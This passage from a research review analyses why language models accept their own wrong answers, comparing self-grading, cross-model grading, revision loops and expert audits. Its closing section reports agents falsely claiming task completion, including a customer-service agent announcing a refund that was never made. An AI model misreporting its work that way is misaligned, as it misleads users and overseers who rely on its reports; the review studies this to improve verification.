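which is highest at p = 1. The model learns to approve all of these answers with complete certainty, including the 30% that are wrong. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct verdicts, instead maximises 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.7. Near misses could suffer from this if they look like answers that are usually right. But the same reward would push the model towards a certain "no" on a group of answers that are mostly wrong, so it favours certainty more than approval.

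In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared three ways of training Qwen3-4B on the same data, which included judgments of its own answers. After supervised training, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Reinforcement learning and training on pairs of better and worse answers both made it overconfident.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The model became overconfident even on wrong answers, and the variance of its confidence shrank from 0.006 to about 0.001. When almost every answer scores that high, a threshold of 0.5 catches very few errors. Neither of these studies directly measured how many more wrong answers the model accepted after training.

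Training data can also leave a model without the habit of correcting itself. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in datasets used for training. The median example contained none in ordinary instruction datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two datasets, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. On school mathematics problems, the blind spot fell from 97% to 35%, although over 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical sources. The model probably learned a general habit of correction rather than the mathematics it needed.

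This is good evidence that training affects whether a model starts to correct an error. It is weaker evidence about leniency, because Tsui again didn't ask the models for verdicts.

### A small difference counts as none

A grader might also have the right answer available, detect that the given answer differs, and treat the difference as too small to matter. This would explain why a model that could produce "Edward VI" still accepts "Edward". If so, the model should accept the same near miss from another writer just as often, and accept it less often when the instructions require an exact answer.

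The clearest support comes from external grading, where Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the right answers and it still failed to catch about two thirds of the under-specified answers it graded. Not knowing the right answers can't explain those misses. A model grading itself would have to work out the right answer before it could judge that its own was only slightly off.

A study of arithmetic errors hints at how a superficial check might work inside a model. According to Kumaran and colleagues, Bertolazzi and colleagues (2025) found that models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters detected planted errors by relying on components that match surface digits, before later layers had finished the calculation. A wrong result could therefore pass if its digits matched the rest of the text. This is only loosely related to treating near misses as equivalent, because matching digits is different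 from deciding that 1878 is close enough to 1887.

Crupi and colleagues' results count against this explanation in the case of code. GPT-4 Turbo rejected nearly all functions that had one small planted bug. If small differences didn't affect its judgments, it should have accepted those functions.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) offers another explanation for missed errors, the "error depth" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, strong models make fewer errors, but theirs are deeper, such as misreading the problem, and so harder to correct, while weak models make more arithmetic slips, which are easy to fix. Of these two types, arithmetic slips are the nearer misses, so the hypothesis implies that near misses are easier to correct.

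Li gave 500 grade-school math problems to each of three older models and collected 346 wrong solutions. The models then judged these solutions and, in a separate test, tried to correct them.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Errors detected | Errors corrected (95% interval) | Share of arithmetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% (6–35%) | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% (20–34%) | 62% |
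| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% (22–37%) | 37% |

DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate model and corrected the smallest share of its errors, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. It corrected 5 of its 30 errors, and 3 more would have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate. Its errors also came from different problems, probably harder ones, so difficulty could explain the gap. A faulty answer key would affect DeepSeek-Chat most. If the key were wrong on 1% of the problems, up to 5 of its 30 supposed errors could be right answers.

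The error types are even less reliable, because each model classified its own mistakes. A model that fails to detect that it misread a problem may well label the mistake an arithmetic error. The classification must also have left out some of DeepSeek-Chat's 30 errors, because the reported shares are 44%, 33% and 22%, and no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44%.

Detection doesn't follow the predicted pattern either. Claude 3 Haiku had a larger share of arithmetic errors than DeepSeek-Chat but detected far fewer of its mistakes. The results also omit false rejection rates, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's 82% detection rate may partly reflect a tendency to call any solution wrong. Error depth is a reasonable explanation, but these results provide only weak evidence for or against it.

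### Telling the explanations apart

The explanation with the best experimental support is that the model's earlier answer influences its grading, because researchers changed only whether the model could see that answer or where it appeared in the conversation. Experiments also show that training can raise confidence and suppress self-correction, though the link to false acceptances is less direct. Selection with a low threshold and shared ignorance are consistent with much of the data, but none of these studies isolates either one. There is little evidence that models grading themselves treat slightly different answers as equivalent.

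A better experiment would start with questions that a model gets wrong and change one thing at a time. It would ask each question many times and use the frequency of each answer to measure how strongly the model favours it.

| Explanation | Change to make | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Selection with a low threshold | Replace the model's error with a foil that it favours equally | It accepts the foil just as often |
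| Shared ignorance | Supply background facts that expose the error | It accepts the error much less often |
| Influence of the earlier answer | Move the same answer to a fresh conversation | It accepts the error less often |
| Training | Test versions of the model from before and after each training stage | Acceptance rises at the stage responsible |
| Small differences treated as equivalence | Ask for the right answer before the verdict | It writes the right answer but still accepts the wrong one |

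Each comparison should include correct answers, to measure how often the model wrongly rejects them. The experimenter should also compare near misses with far misses that the model favours equally, defining nearness by edit distance or another stated measure. If the model still accepts the near misses more often, selection can't be the reason.

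## Do outside graders catch the errors that a model misses in its own work?

External graders can catch errors that a model misses in its own work, but they also accept many wrong answers, especially those of strong models. Two explanations seem to apply. A model may approve its own error because it has already committed to the answer, in which case a grader without that commitment should catch it. The error may also be deceptive enough that other graders miss it too.

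### Fifteen models grade one another

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had fourteen open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. The fifteen models then graded one another's solutions. Each grader reasoned step by step, without seeing the right answer, and judged the solution correct or incorrect.

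Stronger models' errors were harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. Nearly every grader showed the same trend in all three subjects. A model's strength had less effect on how its correct solutions were graded. Most graders accepted at least 70% of correct solutions, whichever model wrote them.

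Question difficulty probably doesn't explain this. Zhou and colleagues compared errors only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. When they grouped problems by difficulty, graders rejected more correct solutions on hard problems, but their false acceptance rate showed no clear trend. Graders often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which causes some of the false rejections. In 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, the grader's own attempt contained a mistake.

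Mistakes in the answer key would have to be very common to explain the gap. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted real errors from both models equally often, at least three quarters of the Qwen3-32B answers counted as errors would have to be correct.

A bigger complication is that Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B both come from Alibaba. Their resemblance may explain some of the fall from 68% to 17%, although the trend among unrelated graders suggests that the writer's strength also matters.

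### Why strong models' errors get through

Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a grader can spot without much understanding of the problem. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then build a consistent argument on that mistake. To test this, they had another model look for surface errors in the solutions, and it found fewer in those written by stronger models.

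This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across fifteen writers. Stronger models differ from weaker ones in many ways, and the same correlation would appear even if surface errors made no difference to graders. A better test would take one model's wrong solutions and compare how often graders accept those with surface errors and those without.

Whether these results support the claim about near misses depends on the measure of closeness. A solution with one slip in its last addition is a near miss by number of faulty steps, and under this explanation it should be fairly easy to catch. A solution that leaves out a case at the start may contain many faulty steps, but it reads well. So the results suggest that plausible errors are hard for any grader to catch, but they provide little evidence about errors that are small in edit distance or number of faults. Crupi and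 colleagues' results with planted bugs in code suggest the same.

An external grader can help a weak model more than a strong one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues kept only the solutions that GPT-4o accepted. This narrowed the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

### Does a grader from another family do better?

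*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared how models grade their own answers, those of other models in the same family (such as Llama 3 models of different sizes), and those of models in other families. The main comparison covered 21 models and nine tasks, from Sudoku to graduate-level science questions.

Models that were better at solving the tasks had higher false acceptance rates on their own answers and on those of their relatives. On answers from other families, their false acceptance rates were slightly lower than those of weaker models. Lu and colleagues also calculated how much a grader could improve on a writer's accuracy if the writer kept trying until the grader accepted an answer:

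gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

The gain was smallest when models graded their own answers and largest when they graded answers from other model families, particularly for the strong reasoning models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of using another family, partly because the errors differ in difficulty. A strong model grading itself sees only errors from a strong writer, but when it grades other families it also sees errors from weak writers, which Zhou and colleagues found easier to catch.

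The gain also depends on how accurate the writer is. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the writer gets half of its answers right, 69% of the accepted answers will be right, a gain of 19 points. If the writer gets 90% right, the gain with the same grader is only 5 points. Strong models therefore have little to gain from self-checking even if they show no bias.

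Lu and colleagues then measured the similarity between twelve models directly. They converted the models' solutions into embeddings and, for each pair of models, averaged the cosine similarity of their solutions to the same problems. Graders accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own. This held for the 24 pairings within families and the 108 across families, and a second measure of similarity showed a trend in the same direction.

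Model strength could also explain some of this pattern. The similarity score covers right solutions as well as wrong ones, so two strong models may look alike partly because they both solve most problems correctly. Graders would then accept more errors from similar models because strong models' errors are harder to catch. A regression with separate terms for grader and writer would help separate the effects of strength and similarity. Jin and colleagues used one for medical images and still found that all six models were more lenient toward their own errors. This is a reason to use a different model as the grader, but it doesn't show that the grader must come from a different family.

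Another reason strong models gain little from checking themselves, according to Lu and colleagues, is that they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Any error left in the final answer has probably survived one check by the same model, so a second check is unlikely to find it, though a model with different weaknesses might.

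### When graders share the same mistakes

Suppose two graders each accept 40% of wrong answers, and a system rejects an answer if either grader does. If the graders' mistakes are independent, the system will accept only 16% of wrong answers. It will still accept 40% if both graders make the same mistakes, because the second catches no errors that the first missed.

In *Great Models Think Alike*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are by how much their mistakes overlap, after adjusting for chance agreement. Model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The mistakes of more capable models were also more alike. If this trend continues, using a grader from another company will provide less and less protection against shared errors.

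### Boundary errors in answers about heart disease

Few studies have a person check the answers that a model grader accepted. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports such a check for answers to 160 questions about European heart disease guidelines. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, split them into individual claims and compared each with passages from the guidelines.

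A doctor then reviewed 100 of the accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict and found five of them wrong. All five were small deviations at a boundary. Two gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. One left 130 out of a target range for blood pressure, one overstated the strength of a recommendation by one class, and one stated the conditions for exercise too broadly.

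All five accepted errors are near misses by type, but they don't show that near misses are harder to catch, because most of the errors that GPT-4.1-mini caught were near misses too. Of the 59 distinct errors that it flagged and the doctor confirmed, 53 were wrong thresholds, strengths, classes or patient groups. Only six were fabrications, in which an answer attributed content to a part of the guideline that didn't contain it. If the accepted errors had the same mix as the caught ones, all five would be near misses about 58% of the time. So the result is what one would expect if GPT-4.1-mini caught near misses and fabrications equally often.

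A second judge refuted three of the five wrong claims and called another unverifiable. It had graded 300 accepted claims, and the doctor reviewed every claim that it refuted but only some of the others. The sample therefore makes the second judge look better at catching errors than it was.

| Second judge's verdict | Accepted claims | Reviewed by the doctor | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 11 | 11 | 3 |
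| Supported or unverifiable | 289 | 89 | 2 |

At a rate of two errors in 89 claims, the full 289 would contain about 6.5. The 300 claims would then contain about 9.5 errors, or 3.2%, and the second judge would have refuted only about a third of them. This estimate is rough because it depends on two errors, but a third is a fairer guide than three out of five.

The second judge, GPT-5.4, had also written the answers, so it was grading its own work, but it had access to the guideline passages. When Masimov and colleagues gave it the claims that GPT-4.1-mini had refuted, it rejected 234 of the 284 that were real errors (82%). GPT-4.1-mini had already caught these errors, so they were probably easier to catch than average. GPT-5.4 also rejected 113 of the 235 refuted claims that agreed with the guidelines. Access to the right passages evidently helps a self-grader reject its errors, but it can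 still misread the passages and reject correct claims.

### Model judges and mathematicians

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with human experts on more than 1,300 university-level proofs. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems, and 48 people with advanced training in mathematics or theoretical computer science graded them. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven models then graded the same proofs on the same scale, with 0.9 or higher counting as a pass.

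The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the judges. The share of sound proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each passed can be derived from their overall pass rates.

| Judge | Sound proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91% | 38% | 1.67 | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 40% | 1.42 | −0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 75% | 1.30 | −1.32 |

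GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest false acceptance rate of the seven judges but still passed more than a third of the flawed proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed three quarters of them, though its sensitivity is only slightly below DeepSeek-V3's. The two differ mostly in their criterion, so Llama 4 Maverick would probably improve a good deal with a stricter pass mark. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all proofs, which is close to the experts' figure only because its false rejections partly offset its false acceptances.

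The grading scale includes a category for near misses, based on how serious the flaw is. A proof gets 0.9 for a small oversight, such as a step without full justification, and 0.75 for a small logical error that doesn't affect the rest. The pass mark lies between the two, so a judge that gives 0.9 to a proof the experts marked 0.75 counts as lenient, though two careful people might disagree about such a proof. In analysis, many proofs got 0.75.

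The false acceptance rates in the table combine these near misses with proofs that the experts gave 0.25 or 0, so they don't show which kind the judges passed more often. But disagreement over small flaws can't account for all of the leniency. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were on average 0.36 higher than the experts', more than twice the gap between 0.75 and 0.9. In complex analysis, though, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 lower than the experts, apparently because they penalised proofs for leaving out steps that specialists take for granted.

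Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether judges favoured proofs by models from their own family. After adjusting for the experts' marks and each judge's general strictness, they found differences of −0.014 to +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. These negligible differences are the best evidence here against a general family effect, because the adjustment for quality uses human marks. Lu and colleagues may have found a larger effect because they didn't adjust for quality in this way, or because they used different tasks and models.

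### Self-checks that catch most errors

Models sometimes grade their own work well. *Hard2Verify* had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade each step of their own solutions to olympiad problems. On all but a few problems, a model graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when solving the problem. *Hard2Verify* takes this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, so a grader may not need to be as capable as the model it grades.

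That comparison is a weak test. A grader that accepts every step matches the writer's score, and it beats that score if it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. Suppose 60 of 100 steps are right, and the grader accepts 58 of those and rejects 10 of the 40 wrong ones. It beats the writer's 60 by grading 68 steps correctly, but its false acceptance rate is 75%. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything correct, so its result in particular is weak evidence of its ability to find errors.

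*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) provides a stronger counterexample. Six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic were asked whether anyone had already studied a given research question. They cited related papers and often exaggerated how much of the question those papers covered. In a fresh session, each system then checked its own claims against the papers, usually with the full text.

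In one test, all the systems worked from the same lists of papers. They made 38 claims that a paper answered the research question or came within one major difference of doing so, and 26 of these claims were wrong. The systems' own checks rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims and kept 9 of the 12 right ones. They therefore accepted 19% of the wrong claims and rejected 25% of the right ones, so they were, if anything, slightly strict. In a larger test with three of the systems, the checks rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 right ones.

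Many of these errors were near misses on the study's 0-to-4 scale for how much of the question a paper covers. In the larger test, 135 of the 138 wrong claims were about papers graded 2, and a grade of 3 would have made the claim right. The systems still rejected most of these claims, which is evidence that self-graders don't always overlook near misses.

These errors may have been unusually easy to catch, because the systems often gave the right judgment when asked directly. GPT-6-Astra judged that 98% of a set of new research questions were unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Much of the problem was in how the answers described earlier work. A model that gives the wrong nationality for a footballer may also get it wrong when asked directly, and it usually has no document to check its answer against.

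Another weakness is that GPT-6-Astra, one of the six systems, also labeled which claims were wrong. In a separate test where the systems searched for papers themselves, the other five rejected 25 of their 28 wrong claims, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-6-Astra agreeing with itself. But if all six systems misread a paper in the same way, neither the labels nor the checks would reveal it, and Zyskind did not have people compare the labels with the papers.

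### Choosing an outside grader

A program is the best grader when the task has an exact test. A short program can check a finished Sudoku, and will accept a wrong grid only if the program has a bug. Most questions have no such test, but a program can sometimes check part of an answer. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a check comparing the numbers and strength of recommendations in each claim with those in the guideline would have caught four of the doctor's five errors. They haven't built it, and it might reject correct claims that use different units or wording.

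Without an exact test, a stronger grader usually helps. The scores in *Hard2Verify* imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 21% of wrong steps, compared with 56% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 90% for Llama-3.3-70B. But a stronger grader helps much less when the problem is too hard for it or the errors are very hard to spot. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was hardly more useful than the small Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems or on solutions written by the strongest models. There is also no stronger model to check the best one available.

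The case for choosing a grader from a different family is weaker. Lu and colleagues favour it, but their comparison doesn't fully separate family from strength, and the experts' marks in *QEDBENCH* show almost no family effect. If two graders are equally capable, it is still sensible to choose the one from a different family, since it might not share the writer's mistakes. Choosing a much weaker grader just because it comes from another family would probably do more harm than good.

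An expert can catch errors that all the models miss, but expert time is scarce. The grading for *QEDBENCH* took more than 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. Experts can save time by first checking answers on which two model graders disagree. In the cardiology audit, the doctor found about one error for every four claims that the second judge had refuted, and about one for every 45 of the rest. Reviewing only the refuted claims would have taken little time but missed roughly two thirds of the errors.

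## What happens when a system relies on the model to check itself?

Suppose a company has a model answer 100 numerical questions and then asks it whether each answer is right. Users see only the answers that the model accepts. Sixty answers are right, 20 are near misses in value (within 5% of the right figure) and 20 are far misses. The acceptance rates in the table are invented.

| | Answers | Acceptance rate | Accepted |
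|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 95% | 57 |
| Near miss | 20 | 75% | 15 |
| Far miss | 20 | 15% | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 75% | 75 |

The filter raises the share of right answers from 60% to 76%, entirely by removing far misses, which fall from 20% of answers to 4%. Near misses remain at 20% of answers, so they go from half of the errors in the original set to 15 of the 18 errors that users see.

This makes the output harder for a person to review. Suppose a reviewer never rejects a right answer and catches 90% of far misses but only 30% of near misses. Without the filter, they would catch 24 of the 40 errors, and 21% of the answers they passed would be wrong. With the filter, they would catch about 7 of the remaining 18 errors, and 16% of the answers they passed would be wrong, so the filter still helps. But the reviewer would now find an error in one answer out of ten instead of one out of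 four, and may conclude that the model needs less review. If they then review less carefully and catch only 60% of far misses and 10% of near misses, more than 20% of the answers they pass will be wrong, about as many as with no filter.

The change in the mix of errors depends on the assumption that the model accepts near misses more readily than far ones. A self-grader that accepted 45% of all wrong answers, whether near or far, would also produce output that was 76% right, but half of its errors would still be far misses. The best evidence for the assumption concerns plausibility, and GPT-4 Turbo caught nearly all of the errors that Crupi and colleagues introduced by making one small change to code.

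### Choosing among several answers

A system can also have the model answer a question several times and pick the answer it thinks is best. Jain (2026), in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, tested this on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a program can mark them without error. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem. At least one was right on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model picked a right one on only 36 (41.9%). On the other 11, it picked a wrong answer even though it had produced a right one.

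Jain also reports this as a share of the possible improvement, 36% for GPT-5.4-mini and 43% for Gemini-3.5-flash. The GPT-5.4-mini figures imply a starting accuracy of about 35%, presumably that of a single solution.

Picking the best of eight answers only requires ranking them, so a model that would accept all eight can still choose well if it is most confident in a right one. Losses from poor choices therefore point to low sensitivity, not necessarily to leniency. Leniency matters more when the system uses yes/no verdicts, because the model may accept several answers that contradict one another. If three of the eight are right, and the model accepts 95% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, a random pick from the accepted answers will be right about 43% of the time, compared with 38% for a random pick from all eight.

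Jain compared two models and found that the stronger one had the larger gap, in percentage points, between producing and choosing right answers. Jain concludes that this gap widens as models improve, but a comparison of two models from different companies can't establish a trend. The conclusion is consistent with *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, which found that training a model to solve problems does little for its ability to check solutions.

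The results on outside graders are also less certain than they look. Across 86 problems, a stronger model from another family raised the number of right choices by three (3.5 percentage points), and a weaker one lowered it by two (2.3 points). Taking the most common of the eight answers did not help, since the solutions to these problems often disagreed.

### Critique and revision

A model can try to fix an answer it doubts instead of discarding it. Early hopes for this method rested partly on the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one, which is true of many problems in computer science. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* argues that this difference in difficulty shouldn't matter to a language model to the extent that it retrieves approximate matches from its training data. In an influential 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues found that without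 outside feedback, the models of the time generally failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems and often made them worse. Some earlier successes had used an answer key to choose which answers the model should revise, which removed the risk of spoiling correct ones.

Newer models do better on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without outside help. The table below shows the results for Claude Haiku 4.5. Its last two columns restate the published figures as shares of the answers that were initially wrong or right.

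| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas (SAT) | 75.6% | 93.6% | 73% | 0% |
| Hard reasoning, open-ended | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

A SAT problem gives a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and asks for a set of values that satisfies all of them. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the list. On this task, revision removed about 66% of the errors on average across the five models. A set of values that breaks only one condition is a near miss, but a model that checks every condition will catch it as surely as it catches a set that breaks many.

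The expert questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. Haiku's accuracy on them rose slightly after revision. It was then right on 12% of the questions it had first got wrong and on 23% of the few it had first got right. A model that ignored its first answer and tried again would produce a similar pattern, so the gain is poor evidence that Haiku recognised its errors. The other four models changed between 27% and 63% of their right answers on these questions to wrong ones.

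Revision also helped more on the kinds of reasoning problem where an answer is easy to check. The average gain had a correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking, as rated by two other models. The SAT results are harder to compare with those from the other tasks, because the models revised their SAT answers directly but wrote a critique first on the rest.

Revision does harm partly because models readily change their answers. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

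### What happens over repeated rounds?

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) built a loop in which a model keeps revising its solution until it judges the answer right. They tested it with eight open models on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. The model writes its solution one step at a time and then judges the answer. If it judges the answer wrong, it looks for the first faulty step, goes back to the step before it and continues from there.

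The loop produced gains of 20–40% over ordinary step-by-step solutions when the verdicts came from an answer key, but did more harm than good when they came from the models themselves. Samanta and colleagues tried a single verdict per round and three rules for combining nine verdicts. The values of d' and c in this table follow from the published error rates.

| Revise if | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d' | c | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed |
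|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single verdict is "wrong" | 32% | 33% | 0.91 | 0.02 | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine says "wrong" | 5% | 69% | 1.11 | 1.05 | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine say "wrong" | 30% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine say "wrong" | 65% | 5% | 1.21 | −1.00 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

With a single verdict, these models accepted wrong answers about as often as they rejected right ones, so they were neither lenient nor strict. Changing the voting rule made them very strict or very lenient, but it hardly improved how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Under every rule, the share of right answers made wrong was larger than the share of wrong answers fixed.

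Whether that lowers accuracy depends on how many answers were right at the start. The single verdict makes 10.9% of right answers wrong and corrects 6.2% of wrong ones, so accuracy would stay the same if 36% of the first answers were right. It would rise on questions hard enough that fewer were right, and fall on easier ones.

The models also flagged more of the wrong answers in later rounds, but they accepted fewer and fewer of the right ones. Samanta and colleagues call this a collapse in specificity, the share of right answers that the grader accepts.

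Some of this collapse would occur even if the model's standard stayed the same, because the right answers it is most likely to accept leave the loop first. Suppose it accepts half of its right answers 95% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. It will accept 67.5% of right answers in the first round, and those left over will come mostly from the second half. If the model gives the same answers again, it will accept only 44% of them in the second round. The right answers still in later rounds are therefore mostly ones the model tends to reject, and each round gives it another chance to replace them.

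How the loop ended was a good guide to whether it had done damage. When the model finally accepted an answer, it had spoiled 2.5% of the answers that were right at first and fixed 6.4% of those that were wrong. It had spoiled 77.4% of the initially right answers when it ran out of rounds, and 51.3% when it called an answer wrong but couldn't find a faulty step. Going back to the first answer in these last two cases turned the overall loss into a gain.

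### A self-grader that rejects too much

In a loop that revises rejected answers, strictness can be as harmful as leniency. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems, of which it got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same solutions without seeing the right answers: Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and the small Llama-3.1-8B. Flash-Lite revised each rejected solution once, using the reviewer's critique.

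| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite (self-review) | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Flash-Lite caught 85% of its own errors, the most of any reviewer. However, its 6-point gain was not statistically significant, while the 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b was.

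Flash-Lite was too strict when reviewing its own answers. It accepted only 15% of its wrong answers, but it also rejected 35% of its right ones. Its criterion c was 0.33, which indicates a bias towards rejecting. In contrast, gpt-oss-20b was lenient, with a c of −0.96, but it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a d' of 2.23 compared with 1.45 for Flash-Lite.

Self-review would have done more damage if Flash-Lite had changed every right answer it rejected. It changed only 3 of these 18 answers, and all three became wrong. In one case, the right answer was 17, but the review cited an irrelevant theorem about circles and Flash-Lite changed the answer to 7. If all 18 had become wrong, its final accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it reached with no review.

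Which reviewer is better depends on what the system does with the verdicts. If it discarded the rejected answers, self-review would leave 41 answers, 83% of them right, while review by gpt-oss-20b would leave 72, 71% of them right. The strict self-grader was less useful for revision, but it would be the better filter for someone willing to lose many right answers.

These results come from one model solving 100 problems, and the difference in final accuracy between self-review and review by gpt-oss-20b could be due to chance (p = 0.24). gpt-oss-20b may also be better at this kind of mathematics, so the difference may not come from who wrote the solutions. A usage limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews. Tanveer counted these as acceptances, which made gpt-oss-20b look more lenient than it was and may have hidden a few false rejections. All three reviewers received only the last 2,000 characters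 of each solution, and Flash-Lite may have rejected some right answers because the earlier steps were missing.

In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to recognise a correct step when it was their own. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out the laws of imaginary worlds, including one where force equals mass times velocity. They made predictions from these laws and then reviewed their own work. When the work contained an error, the models wrongly reported none at least two thirds of the time.

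In the hardest of Zhang's worlds, the models nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often got its size wrong because they fell back on ordinary physics. Many of these errors were therefore of the near-miss type. But all 15 attempts in that world contained errors, so the results can't show how often the models would have rejected correct work.

### Agents that report success

Many systems don't check an agent's claim that it has finished a task before acting on it. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared such claims with actual results on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a desktop computer. It tested both a system built on Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus and a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

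| | System with qwen3.7-plus | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 (80%) | 113 (31%) |
| Claims of completion | 331 | 214 |
| False claims | 64 (19%) | 118 (55%) |
| Failures that ended in a claim | 64 of 71 (90%) | 118 of 248 (48%) |
| Successes that ended in a claim | 267 of 290 (92%) | 96 of 113 (85%) |

The stronger system's claims of completion gave a user almost no information about whether it had succeeded. Although 81% of them were true, it solved 80% of the tasks overall, and it claimed completion about as often when it had failed as when it had succeeded. (The successes probably include 20 impossible tasks that it rightly refused. Without those, it claimed completion in about 99% of its successes.) More than half of the weaker agent's claims were false, but they were more informative because it made them much more often after a success than after a failure.

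The stronger system could declare failure but never did in about 9,100 calls to the model. Its notes sometimes mentioned problems. In one run, it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and later reported the task as done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception.

They also report that the weaker agent admitted failure 142 times, and they suggest that greater capability made the stronger one less willing to report trouble. There may be a simpler explanation. The weaker agent made no claim of completion in 147 runs, and the same number of runs reached the 100-step limit. Most of its admissions therefore seem to come from runs that hit the limit, and they may be weak evidence of how well it judged its own work.

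At least 51 of the stronger system's 64 false claims came from runs that scored zero, since only 13 of its 71 failures earned partial credit. These runs were far misses by score, but some may have been near misses by number of faults, because one small fault, such as saving a file in the wrong place, can result in a score of zero.

False claims of completion were more likely after long runs. The stronger system's claims were correct 88% of the time when made within 10 steps, but 41% of the time when made after more than 50. Hard tasks probably cause both the long runs and the failures, but a reviewer with little time could still start with the longest runs.

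AI customer service agents also commonly claim success when they have failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated conversations with agents from eight model families. In one, the agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of either. When agents failed, they falsely claimed success 45% of the time on airline tasks and 47% of the time on retail tasks.

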